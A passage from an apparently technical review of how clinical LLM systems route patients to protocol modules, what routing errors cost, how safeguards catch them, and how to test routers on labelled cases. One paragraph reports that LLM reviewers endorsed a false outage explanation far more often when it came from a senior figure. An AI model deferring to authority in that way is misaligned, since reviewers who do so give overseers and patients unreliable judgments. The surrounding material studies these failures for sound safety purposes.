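One of the people described was a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when it also contained normal blood test results, which had no bearing on his risk of suicide. The added results may have reduced the influence of the sentence about pills, as can happen when a router compares whole texts, but the responses alone can't show why the trigger failed. The banner was also less reliable for people who had thought of a method than for someone who had not.

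The same test included 64 responses to only two kinds of emergency, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In 33 of them, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, the tool identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing but stated that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure, and it still did not recommend emergency care.

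How often this happens outside the test is uncertain, because the prompts required the tool to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) varied the format with other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. On an asthma case they had written, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts with letters, but recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts where it could answer freely.

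On the original emergency cases, the effect was reversed. Six models gave too low a level of urgency in 17% of responses with the original format and in 50% with free text. All the free-text errors were recommendations to see someone the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. The published miss rate therefore depends heavily on the format and the scoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show whether its crisis banner is unreliable.

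According to DHInsights, OpenAI objected that the tool is meant for conversations in which users add details when asked. The researchers replied that real patients' descriptions would often be less complete than the test cases. Both points are reasonable, so a fair test would have to let the tool ask questions and give it the kind of muddled answers people provide.

A model can also recognise a crisis but give incomplete advice, which in routing terms means that the trigger worked but the module left something out. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with the user's messages written by clinicians. When a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one recommended resource, such as a specific crisis service, 35.3% of the time. In most of those conversations the model offered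 some other route to human help, but in 18% its final reply offered none.

Two smaller tests of general chatbots also found gaps. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports complete crisis responses in 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* includes 50 answers from each model about high-risk breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

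Developers who rely on general health benchmarks could easily miss such failures. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that self-harm and suicidal thoughts together made up less than 0.7% of the queries it examined. Only 9 of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts came from conversation-based benchmarks.

### What other agents do with a routing error

It is also unclear whether later software would catch a routing error, and the closest evidence is not clinical. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated offices staffed by LLM agents. In one simulation, a router had to choose a legal, commercial or general agent to review a software contract. Only the legal agent could look up the company's policies, which were needed to recognize that an ordinary-looking clause about data storage broke the rules.

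The router bypassed the legal agent in 149 of 240 runs. All ten models tested made this mistake, at rates from 17% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 92% for Mistral Large 3. The setup encouraged the mistake because the router had a tight deadline and the legal agent's instructions pushed that agent to give a cautious estimate of several days. When the researchers relaxed the router's deadline, misrouting fell from 23 of 30 runs to 6 of 30. A busy emergency department could create similar pressure if designers rewarded a router for speed.

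The router then summarised the chosen agent's review for an approver, using a template with no space for the reviewer's identity. The approver learned who the reviewer was in only nine runs. The full chain of failures reached approval in only six runs, so a common routing error rarely led to the worst outcome. The contract had two more visible problems, which may have given approvers other reasons to hold it back.

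Chen and colleagues tested recovery more directly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through a chain of arithmetic steps and inserted one fault, with 30 runs for each type of fault. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation by hand and always reached the right final answer, but it never got the right answer when a value in its context was corrupted. Retrying didn't help because the corrupted value was still there.

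The pattern held when the researchers presented the arithmetic as a loan application, although recovery from tool faults fell to 70%. In a further test, the model recovered from 67% of the faults that did not involve a tool when it also received the correct earlier value, but from 8% when it did not.

A wrong module is more like corrupted context than a failed tool, because it produces no error message. Running the heart-attack module again would lead to the same recommendation. But the comparison is imperfect. Each arithmetic step depended on the one before, so an uncorrected error was bound to spread, whereas a clinical agent that still has the whole record has more chances to notice a contradiction.

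Agents can fail to act on evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an LLM to examine 95 failed runs of general-purpose agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Similarly, the constructed patient's record contained both blood pressures from the start. The sample included only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents notice and correct errors.

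### Whether clinicians would catch it

Many designs rely on a clinician to make the final check, but that check can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other information contradicts it. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that patients act on medical advice from LLMs regardless of its quality. Clinicians have more knowledge to challenge such advice, but none of the tests above measured how often they accept a recommendation from the wrong module.

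Misrouting may be especially hard for clinicians to catch. An invented drug dose might look odd to a doctor, but advice from the wrong module can be coherent, properly referenced and close to what the doctor already suspected. A nurse who noticed the difference between the patient's arms might also assume that the system had accounted for it.

Using a second LLM as the reviewer might not solve this. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, LLM reviewers had to find the cause of a computer outage. They endorsed a false explanation in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern, but in 20% when it came from a vice-president with power over them. A clinical reviewer model might similarly defer to a senior doctor's working diagnosis in the notes.

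The estimated risk depends heavily on how often staff catch unsafe advice. In the invented table, 30 of the 10,000 patients had a dissection and received unsafe advice from the heart-attack module. If staff caught 80% of those errors, the advice would affect the care of 6 patients. If they caught only 5%, it would affect 28 or 29. Until a hospital has measured its own staff's catch rate, it should assume a low one.

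## Catching and containing routing errors

If staff catch few of the router's errors, the system has to stop more of them earlier. The table lists six protections in the order they would apply to a case, with their typical drawbacks.

| Protection | Extra LLM calls | Delay | False alarms | Error it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency check before the router | None if it uses fixed rules | Almost none | Some, from words taken out of context | An emergency in words the rules do not cover |
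| Validation of the router's output | None, or one retry | Almost none | Few | A valid choice of the wrong module |
| Fallback route | None | The wait for a clinician | Cases a module could have handled | A confident wrong choice |
| Running more modules | At least one per added module | Small if they run in parallel | More with each module | A finding nobody recorded, or a problem no module covers |
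| Second check of the whole record | At least one | Usually seconds | Depends on how cautious the check is | A mistake both models make |
| Clinician's review | None | Minutes or more | The clinician can dismiss some | A skipped module that seems reasonable |

### Emergency checks before the router

The simplest protection is a fixed list of emergencies that go straight to a person. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Healink, a system that answers patients' questions after they leave hospital. Its triggers include chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis (a life-threatening allergic reaction) and suicidal thoughts. When one fires, the system alerts a clinician and no LLM writes a reply. The triggers are hard-coded, so they don't depend on the LLM recognising the danger.

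Guan and colleagues scored Healink's answers to 400 real follow-up questions and removed parts of its memory and retrieval agents to see what each contributed. They report no such test of the emergency triggers, so the share of emergencies the triggers would miss is unknown.

*MAGR-TCM* (Lv, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did test a check of this kind, but on only 30 cases. Its system advises home users of Traditional Chinese Medicine about gynaecological problems, and scans each message for terms such as "shock", "massive hemorrhage" and "severe pain". The scan stopped all 10 emergencies and let all 20 routine cases through. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%, and the false alarm rate as high as 16%. The scan runs before the steps that correct spelling and mark symptoms the patient denies. If it only matches words, a misspelled "hemorrhage" could get past it and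 "no severe pain" could set it off.

*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India that has a more elaborate check. Rules first search each message for explicit danger signs, but ignore a match if a word such as "no" or "without" appears in the preceding 50 characters. In "I have no appetite and heavy bleeding", the "no" would therefore cancel the match for bleeding. When no rule fires, the software compares the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms, so it might still recognise the bleeding.

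Jha and colleagues tested the whole system on 450 messages, 270 of which needed same-day or emergency care. The check that runs before the chatbot answers escalated only 103 messages, so it caught at most 38% of the 270. Most of the rest depended on a later check of the chatbot's answer.

Emergency checks also can't distinguish between two emergencies. A chest-pain trigger would bring a clinician to the constructed patient sooner, but it would not prompt anyone to consider a dissection as well as a heart attack.

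### Checking the router's output

Ordinary code can check that the router's output is usable. *An agentic AI- and n8n automation-powered maternal care framework* (Thippa, Ainarappan and Suganya, 2026) describes a prototype for monitoring high-risk pregnancies at home. Statistical models score the patient's risks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash uses the scores, her symptoms and guideline passages to write a summary and assign a priority. Low-priority cases go to a chatbot, medium ones to a clinical inbox and high ones to an on-call clinician.

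The software first checks that the output contains the required fields and a permitted priority. If the output is missing, invalid or unreadable, the case should go to a person and never to the chatbot, because a broken output doesn't show how ill the woman is.

The check needs no LLM call, and the whole workflow took about 1.2 seconds on average in a simulation with 500 invented patients. Thippa and colleagues did not measure how often the output was invalid or the workflow failed. They also warn that a valid format does not make the content correct. If Gemini gave low priority to a woman with a severe headache and high blood pressure, the output would pass the check and the workflow would send her to the chatbot.

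### The fallback route

Fallback routes differ considerably in safety. Healink escalates a case when an LLM call takes too long. When Lv and colleagues' system detects no symptoms in a message, it searches the web and an LLM writes an answer. The messages it is least able to interpret can therefore get an answer without a clinician seeing them.

Healink has a fallback problem too. After checking for emergency triggers, it compares each question with the patient's record and ends the session, with an explanation, if the symptoms do not fit the known diagnosis. This may keep it from answering questions about somebody else, but a new complication or a wrong diagnosis at discharge would also cause a mismatch. Sending all mismatches to a clinician would be safer.

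Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, propose three outcomes for an agent that helps manage chronic disease:

- The agent acts alone, for example by sending a refill reminder.
- A clinician reviews the proposal, but it goes ahead if the clinician does not respond in time.
- Nothing happens until a clinician decides.

The middle option is risky for a protocol router. If the wrong module proposed a drug and the clinician was too busy to respond, the patient would get the drug by default. Singh and colleagues use this option for standard increases in medication, which look routine even when the wrong module proposes them.

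Their design also detects unusual patients separately from measuring the model's confidence, because a model can be confident about a kind of patient it has never seen. A router needs a separate check for unusual patients too, because a fallback triggered only by low scores, like the Large Cancer Assistant's, won't catch a confident wrong choice.

The main drawback of the fallback route is the clinician time it takes. If 100 of 1,000 daily cases took this route and each needed five minutes, they would take one clinician more than eight hours a day. Singh and colleagues expect at least 70% of routine scheduling and outreach to need no review, but their simulation did not include clinicians' reviews, so the figure is only an estimate.

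### Running the top few modules

A router that often ranks the right module second or third can run several of the top-ranked modules. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. LLMs wrote 2,000 opening statements from imaginary patients, 20 for each flowchart, and a text-similarity search ranked the flowcharts for each statement.

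| Flowcharts kept | Right one included | Misses per 1,000 patients | Flowcharts to run per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.14% | 179 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 95.29% | 47 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 97.71% | 23 | 5,000 |

Keeping three flowcharts instead of one requires about 15 extra runs for each miss it prevents, while going from three to five requires about 83. Having an LLM choose one flowchart from the top ten helped much less than keeping three, raising accuracy only to 84.66%. Many errors involved symptoms that patients mention together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, and running both modules makes sense in these cases.

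Each statement had only one correct flowchart, so the test doesn't show how often the top three would include both flowcharts for a patient who needs two. Running three flowcharts could also mean asking the patient three sets of questions. Liu and colleagues suggest showing the top three to the patient as possibly relevant, which avoids the extra questions but leaves part of the routing to the patient.

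### Seven red flags for headache

Another design divides one complaint among several specialist agents. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis in primary care*, applied it to secondary headaches, which are headaches caused by another condition, such as bleeding or infection. They reviewed ten guidelines, extracted 141 features and reduced them to seven red flags:

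- thunderclap headache, which is severe and reaches its peak very quickly
- meningismus, signs such as a stiff neck that suggest irritation of the membranes around the brain
- papilloedema, swelling of the optic nerve where it enters the eye
- signs of temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head
- systemic illness
- a focal neurological deficit
- a first or worst-ever headache in someone aged 40 or older

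Each red flag has its own agent. An LLM router, called the orchestrator, reads the case and returns a list of agents to run, a short reason and supporting quotations. The chosen agents then run in parallel, and each answers yes or no with an explanation.

An empty list is valid output if the orchestrator finds no criteria met, so a format check would not reveal that it had missed all of a patient's red flags. Software could check that the quotations appear in the note, but this would only catch invented evidence for the agents the orchestrator chose.

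#### What the "manual fan-out" repairs

Small models sometimes name an agent but fail to call it. Wu and colleagues added a "manual fan-out" function to run the missed agents, but the paper describes it in three different ways.

| Description | Could it recover a red flag the orchestrator never noticed? |
|---|---|
| It runs agents that the orchestrator named but did not call | No |
| It reviews the case to see which agents should have run, and leaves unrelated ones idle | Only if the review notices more than the orchestrator did |
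| It runs every agent that has not yet run, for "complete agent coverage" | Yes, if the specialist agent recognises it |

The paper's worked example fits the first description. The orchestrator identifies signs of meningismus and temporal arteritis but calls only the meningismus agent, and the fan-out then runs the temporal arteritis agent. This usefully repairs an error in execution, but the fan-out would have had no unfinished call to find if the orchestrator had never noticed the temporal arteritis.

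The paper also reports that the system gave a yes/no answer for all seven red flags in the evaluation. That could mean all seven agents ran, or that the software counted each skipped agent as a "no". Anyone copying the design should decide which they want, because the difference affects cost and safety.

#### Results on 90 cases

Wu and colleagues tested five open models on 90 cases labelled by two headache specialists. Most of the cases came from published case reports. The table compares the full system, whose agents received criteria from the guidelines, with a single model that received a short question. Recall and F1 are averages across cases.

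| Model | Single model: recall | Single model: F1 | Full system: recall | Full system: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.806 | 0.542 | 0.796 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.606 | 0.474 | 0.735 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.689 | 0.568 | 0.726 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.644 | 0.557 | 0.717 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.689 | 0.530 | 0.704 | 0.519 |

The best F1 was 0.605, which Wu and colleagues consider insufficient for clinical use. They write that the full system had the highest F1 for every model, but in their results table Llama-3.1-8b did slightly better alone. With Qwen-30b, the full system had a higher F1 than the single model because it reported fewer false red flags, not because it found more real ones. Precision rose from 0.498 to 0.600.

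The guideline criteria helped only when combined with the specialist agents. Adding them to the single-model setup lowered F1 for all five models, and agents given only short questions did worse than the single-model setup for four of the five.

The paper gives no separate score for routing, so a missed red flag could be the orchestrator's error or a specialist agent's. In one published example, Llama-3.1-8b reported a patient's systemic illness but not his meningismus. The output has no entry for meningismus, so a reader can't tell whether the relevant agent answered "no" or never ran. Running all seven agents without the orchestrator would have helped separate these errors.

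These models have 8 to 30 billion parameters, so the scores do not show what current leading models can do. Stronger models would probably do better, but *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares LLMs' triage advice with physicians' judgement, found that even strong models can miss needed care, recommend unnecessary care and change their advice because of clinically irrelevant wording.

### Selective routing or all seven modules

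With only seven modules, a designer could drop the orchestrator and run them all. The following count shows what this would gain and cost for 1,000 people with headache. It assumes that 370 of them have one red flag each. The proportion comes from *The impact of headache disorders*, which found at least one red flag in 67 of 180 emergency patients at an Irish hospital. The error rates are invented:

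- The orchestrator names 90% of the modules patients need and 10% of those they don't.
- A module that runs recognises its red flag 90% of the time and reports it wrongly in 5% of patients who don't have it.
- Without a repair function, one in ten of the calls to named modules fails.

| Design | LLM calls | Red flags found (of 370) | False reports | Patients without a red flag who get a false report (of 630) |
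|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, failed calls not repaired | 1,896 | 270 | 30 | 20 |
| Selective, failed calls repaired | 1,996 | 300 | 33 | 22 |
| All seven modules | 7,000 | 333 | 332 | 190 |

In the repaired design, the orchestrator makes 1,000 calls and selects 333 needed modules and 663 unneeded ones, adding 996 calls. The needed modules find 90% of 333 red flags, or 300. If all seven modules run, they find 90% of 370, or 333, but the chances for a false report rise to 6,630. A patient without any red flag then has a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of getting at least one false report.

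Repairing failed calls is worth doing because it recovers 30 red flags for 100 extra calls and adds hardly any false reports. Running everything finds another 33 red flags, but it needs about 5,000 more calls and falsely reports red flags in 168 more patients. At the Irish hospital, 91% of patients with a red flag had a CT scan of the brain. If staff treated false reports the same way, running everything would lead to about 153 more needless scans.

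The gain of 33 may also be an overestimate, because it is calculated as if the orchestrator and the modules make mistakes independently. If both use the same model, they may miss the same faint clue. If they always missed the same patients, running every module would find no additional red flags.

The extra calls are probably the smaller drawback. Seven modules running in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, and skipping the orchestrator saves a step. On a single hospital computer, however, the calls might have to queue.

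Running every module is reasonable for seven dangerous conditions if each module begins with a simple step, such as asking how quickly the headache reached its peak. It is much harder to justify if every "yes" leads to a scan. With 100 modules at the same error rate, there would be about five false reports per patient, so in a large catalogue only the red-flag modules could run on everyone.

Running everything cannot recover a finding that nobody wrote down. *Headache in the Neurological Emergency Department* reviewed the notes of 1,020 patients at a German hospital. No note covered all nine red flags on the researchers' list, and none recorded whether the patient had a thunderclap headache. Thunderclap headache was the most common red flag in Wu and colleagues' test cases, so their notes were probably far more complete on this point than ordinary ones. Their agents also had to answer yes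 or no, so they could not mark a finding as unknown.

The catalogue also has gaps. Wu and colleagues mention pregnancy and recent childbirth as warning signs for secondary headache, but neither is among the seven red flags. If a woman developed a headache soon after giving birth and had none of the seven, every module could correctly answer "no".

### A second check of the whole record

A second check can catch problems that the router and the selected module both missed. In MATRI, the second check escalated 160 messages that had passed the first, and at least 136 of them needed care. Together, the two checks found 239 of the 270 messages that needed care and raised 24 false alarms among the other 180. They found 97% of the immediate emergencies but only 80% of the cases that needed care the same day.

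This check looks for signs of risk in the chatbot's answer, which can work in MATRI because the chatbot answers from a broad set of guidelines. An agent confined to the heart-attack module might write an answer that mentions no signs of a dissection, so the checker in a protocol router should read the original record.

The first complaint can mislead a checker too. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models rely too heavily on the patient's main complaint and fail to account for later evidence. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a patient with heart disease who mentioned chest tightness but asked whether the problem was anxiety. The model focused on anxiety and advised emergency care only if certain symptoms occurred. Clinicians judged this a mistake because the chest tightness already called for urgent instructions. A checker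 given only a summary about anxiety could easily approve the answer.

The checker should therefore work without the router's choice or reasons. It could list every red flag in the record, and ordinary code could then compare the list with the modules that ran. The anchoring study used a similar step to label its conversations, asking two LLMs to find red flags in what came after the main complaint.

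In the headache example, one such check per patient would add 1,000 calls. If it found half of the 37 red flags that the orchestrator never named, the modules would confirm about 17 of them. This is roughly half the gain from running every module, with about a fifth of the extra calls. The checker would also add false alarms.

Using a different model for the check may help, but two models can make the same mistake. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) found that agreement between two models was fairly reliable for messages that needed only self-care, but not for those that needed urgent clinician review. The test set had only 26 emergencies, too few to establish that agreement is reliable for them. It is safer to send messages to a person when the models disagree than to treat agreement as proof that the routing is correct.

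Checking the answer's quality is no substitute for checking the routing. In Lv and colleagues' system, the final check mainly scores whether the answer is relevant to the question and faithful to the retrieved material, and advice from the wrong module could score well on both. The check also took 12.5 of the 28 seconds needed for an average reply.

### What the clinician sees

The last protection is a clinician who can see what the system left out. Most designs display only the selected module's advice. Wu and colleagues' orchestrator gives a reason for the agents it selects, but its output format has no place for a reason for each one it skips. For the constructed patient, a better display might look like this:

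| Module | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Ran | Severe chest pain |
| Dissection | Skipped | Left-arm blood pressure missing |

A doctor or nurse could see from the second row that someone needs to measure the pressure in his left arm or find it in the notes. With only "No criteria met", they could not tell that this reading was missing.

Explanations can also make a wrong decision more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to a computer more when its output is hard to verify. The display should therefore show the recorded findings, mark any that are missing, and keep the model's explanation short.

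Experience only partly protects doctors from accepting a wrong suggestion. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The AI was simulated and the task was not routing, so these figures can't predict how often doctors would accept the wrong module.

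Listing every skipped module would also create work for staff. With 100 modules, almost the whole list would be irrelevant to any one patient, and staff would soon stop reading it. The display could instead show only skipped red-flag modules, starting with those that lacked a measurement. A clinician may not see this list in time if the router sends the patient to a chatbot or a routine queue, so the emergency check and the second check need to run on those cases too.

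## Testing the router on labelled cases

To measure how often a router fails, and how often the protections catch the failure, a hospital has to run the system on cases for which clinicians have already chosen the correct modules. Collecting and labelling those cases is most of the work. The scoring is simple arithmetic, but a badly chosen score can make a dangerous router look excellent.

### Building the test set

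The cases should be real records from the place where the router will be used, with the typing errors and empty fields left in. Each record should stop at the point where the router would have run. If the labellers can see a later scan showing a torn aorta, they may label the dissection module as needed even when nothing recorded earlier suggested a dissection.

At least two clinicians should then separately list every module the patient needed, without seeing the router's choice, which could sway them. Torlén, Kurland and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, used a similar procedure for 26 scripted emergency calls in Sweden. Eight experts each assigned a medical condition and a priority without seeing the others' answers, then agreed on one answer over two telephone conferences and a meeting.

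The final diagnosis is easier to collect but a poor substitute. In *PRISM-Consult*, Levine, Santerre and colleagues (2025) used a small statistical classifier, rather than an LLM, to route emergency patients to one or more of five specialist models, such as cardiac or pulmonary. They labelled each patient by the eventual diagnosis. If a man's sudden, severe chest pain turned out to come from a bruised chest wall, he would be labelled as needing only the musculoskeletal model. Sending him to the cardiac model as well would count as an error, even if any doctor would have wanted to check his heart and aorta.

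Clinicians will sometimes disagree, and the test set should keep those cases. Here are three invented ones:

| Case | First clinician | Second clinician | Label to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constructed patient with unequal blood pressures | Dissection | Dissection, heart attack | Dissection needed, heart attack disputed |
| Sudden chest pain and new weakness in one arm | Dissection, stroke | Dissection, stroke | Both needed |
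| Request for a repeat prescription | None | None | None needed |

Testers can score the router twice, first counting disputed modules as needed and then as not needed. If the two scores are far apart, the clinicians should agree on what those modules are for before anyone tunes the router.

A test that excludes disputed cases is easier than practice. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested a telephone triage system that selects one of 314 nursing guidelines, uses an LLM to answer the guideline's questions, and determines the level of care in code. When two nurse editors disagreed about a test scenario, the team revised or discarded it. The system chose the right level of care in 95% of the 566 remaining scenarios, but in only 41% and 58% of cases in two outside sets of written cases. Removing disagreements explains only part of this gap. The guidelines' publisher had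 written the 566 scenarios to test particular questions, while the outside cases left out details, as real callers do, and clinical experts judged that they couldn't be settled without asking the caller more questions.

The set should also include patients who need several modules or none. Each ALLMTS scenario has only one reference guideline. Levine and colleagues included only patients whose eventual diagnosis belonged to one of their five models, so their test couldn't show how the router handles other patients.

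Before tuning starts, the team should split the labelled cases into two sets, with no patient in both, and hold one set back to run the finished router on once. If someone then changes a trigger because the router made a mistake on a held-back case, the next accuracy estimate needs new cases.

The team should also save the router's original selections. *Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026), which describes a telephone triage agent for eye problems, disqualifies several of the project's earlier comparisons because a hand-written rule had silently replaced the model's stored answer whenever the two disagreed. This happened in 19 to 44 cases per run. The original answers had not been saved, so the researchers could not rescore them.

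### Scoring the selections

Exact-set match is the share of cases in which the router selected all the needed modules and no others. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) used it to test a Korean chatbot that explains health-checkup results. An LLM identifies the user's requests, and a fixed map sends each one to an agent. On 120 questions that each combined two to four requests, the system ran exactly the right agents 113 times, or 94.2%.

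Those questions called for 277 agent runs, and the reported recall of 0.989 means that the router missed about three. Recall pooled over all the agents can be this high even when one agent's recall is much lower. Only 18 of the questions needed the agent that judges a number supplied by the user, so if all three misses were among those 18, that agent's recall was 83%. Only a separate recall figure for each agent would show this.

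A common case type can hide a weak module in the same way. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) tests routers for computer operations on 351 requests, 289 of which were of one type. Almost all of those began with the word "map", which a keyword rule caught, so every router had high overall accuracy. The same rules did badly on database queries that users had phrased as "show me". An LLM routed most of these correctly, but a router that combined the rules with an LLM misrouted some of them because its rules overrode the LLM.

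Exact-set match has a different weakness: it treats a needless ankle module and a missed dissection as equally bad. Levine and colleagues propose a severity-weighted score for each case:

Cost = Σ λ_d (over needed modules d that the router left out) + γ × (number of modules it selected needlessly)

Here λ_d is the weight for missing module d, and γ is the weight for each needless selection. The activation threshold earlier used weights of 50 for a missed dissection and 1 for a needless module. With these weights, if the router runs the heart-attack module in place of the dissection module, the penalty is 51. If it runs both when only dissection was needed, the penalty is 1. Exact-set match counts both cases as failures.

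Levine and colleagues could not calculate this score because they had not kept the router's selections for every patient. Their published results are also inconsistent. Each patient had only one correct model, so the share of patients for whom the router selected at least one correct model must equal the share for whom it selected all of them, but the paper reports 100% and 94.2%. It also reports a recall of 96.5% for life-threatening conditions, which is below the 98% target and would be impossible if the 100% were right. Even the 96.5% may overstate the router's recall, since a heart patient sent only to the pulmonary model counted as a success.

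### When few patients need the module

Suppose 10,000 patients pass through a router and 100 of them (1%) need the dissection module. The router includes the module for 95% of the patients who need it (its recall) and leaves it out for 95% of those who don't (its specificity).

The router finds 95 of the 100 patients and misses 5. It also selects the module for 495 (5%) of the other 9,900 people, so its precision is 95 out of 590, or about 16%.

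A router that never selected the module would be correct for 9,900 of the 10,000 patients. The table compares the two routers and one that always selects the module, using the weights of 50 and 1.

| Router | Accuracy | Missed | False selections | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 95% specificity | 95% | 5 | 495 | 745 |
| Never selects the module | 99% | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Always selects the module | 1% | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

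The useless router, which never selects the module, has higher accuracy than the working router. It has lower weighted error only if a miss is less than about 5.2 times as bad as a false selection.

Staff who find the low precision tiresome may ask for a "more accurate" router, and higher specificity would help them much more than higher recall, because most of the patients selected are among the 9,900 who don't need the module. Raising specificity to 99% would lift precision to 49%, while raising recall to 100% would lift it only to 17%.

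The same router would have a precision of 95% if half the patients in a test set needed the module. Testers should therefore recalculate precision using the share of patients at their own hospital who need the module, as with the chatbot's crisis detector.

### What an overall figure hides

In a large example from emergency dispatch, Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025) analysed 96,099 ambulance calls from the region around Quebec City (*Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*). Call-takers assigned each call a complaint and a severity code, which set its priority. The researchers compared that priority with the paramedics' later decision on whether the patient needed urgent transport. Of the patients who needed it, 94.5% had received an urgent dispatch, though the results varied considerably between individual complaints.

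| Complaint | Calls | Needed urgent transport | Share of those sent an urgent dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 11,183 | 3,393 | 100% |
| Back pain | 1,886 | 54 | 72% |
| Sick person | 14,322 | 1,375 | 69% |
| Abdominal pain | 3,967 | 343 | 64% |

Every chest-pain call received an urgent dispatch, so the perfect score for chest pain required no judgement about severity. The same was true of eight other complaints. These nine complaints accounted for 62% of the patients who needed urgent transport. Without them, the overall score falls from 94.5% to about 85%. "Sick person", a broad category for general illness, made up 429 of the 1,082 misses.

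The choice of denominator also matters. Nicoletta and colleagues define undertriage as the share of urgent patients who received a non-urgent dispatch, but their printed figures are the share of non-urgent dispatches that went to patients who turned out to be urgent. For "sick person" they print 6%, while their own definition gives 31%. Someone judging whether a router misses urgent patients needs the rate as they define it.

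The study measures priority, not the choice of complaint, so it can't show how many of these patients the call-taker put under the wrong protocol. The paramedics' decision is also only an indirect measure of how ill the patient was.

### How many cases are enough

Recall for a rare module is measured on only the few test patients who needed it. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) reports one missed critical patient as a miss rate of 7.7%, which implies 13 critical patients. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 36%. The missed patient had white discharge with itching and burning, symptoms that more often suggest a minor infection than an emergency. The label may have been wrong, in which case the miss rate would be zero.

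A perfect score leaves doubt too. If the router's true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses nobody among n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Cases that needed the module, with no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate |
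|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

To show that a router misses fewer than 1% of the patients who need a module, a test must therefore include 299 such patients, and the router must miss none of them. If it misses one, the test must include 473.

At a base rate of 1%, a random sample would have to include about 29,900 patients to contain 299 who needed the module. Testers can instead search old records for a final diagnosis of dissection, a CT aortogram, or a death or return visit soon after chest pain. They should not search with the router's own triggers, which would never find the patients those triggers miss. They still need a separate random sample to measure false selections. A hospital that sees 20 suitable patients a year would need 15 years to collect 299, so several hospitals would have to pool their cases.

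Running the same case many times is no substitute for testing different cases. Torlén and colleagues analysed 1,293 simulated calls, but these came from 53 call-takers working through the same 26 scripts, so the calls provide much more evidence about call-takers than about the range of patients who might ring. Similarly, running one dissection case 299 times would show only how consistently the router handles that case.

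### Separating routing errors from module errors

Bad advice can come from the wrong module or from an error in the right one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes an exercise on sending patients to disease pathways in which students must report the two kinds of error separately. Evaluations of published systems often don't separate them. Wu and colleagues' headache system has no separate routing score, and the sensitivity reported for CDR-Agent covers only correctly selected rules.

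Janiszewski and colleagues knew the right guideline for every scenario but published scores only for the level of care. A correct level doesn't prove that the system started with the right guideline, because some questions link to a more suitable one, and a "yes" makes the system switch. The researchers also compared two ways of using the selected guideline. Answering its questions one by one was 95% accurate, and letting the LLM read the whole text and choose was 90% accurate. Both versions used the same selection step, so the comparison evaluates the modules that use the guideline, not the router.

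A better test runs each case three times, once with the modules the router chose, once with the modules the clinicians labelled, and once with a deliberately wrong module. Everything else stays the same, including the LLM, the record and the general tools. Clinicians then rate the final advice without knowing which run produced it.

| Router's choice | Correct module | Wrong module | Likely explanation |
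|---|---|---|---|
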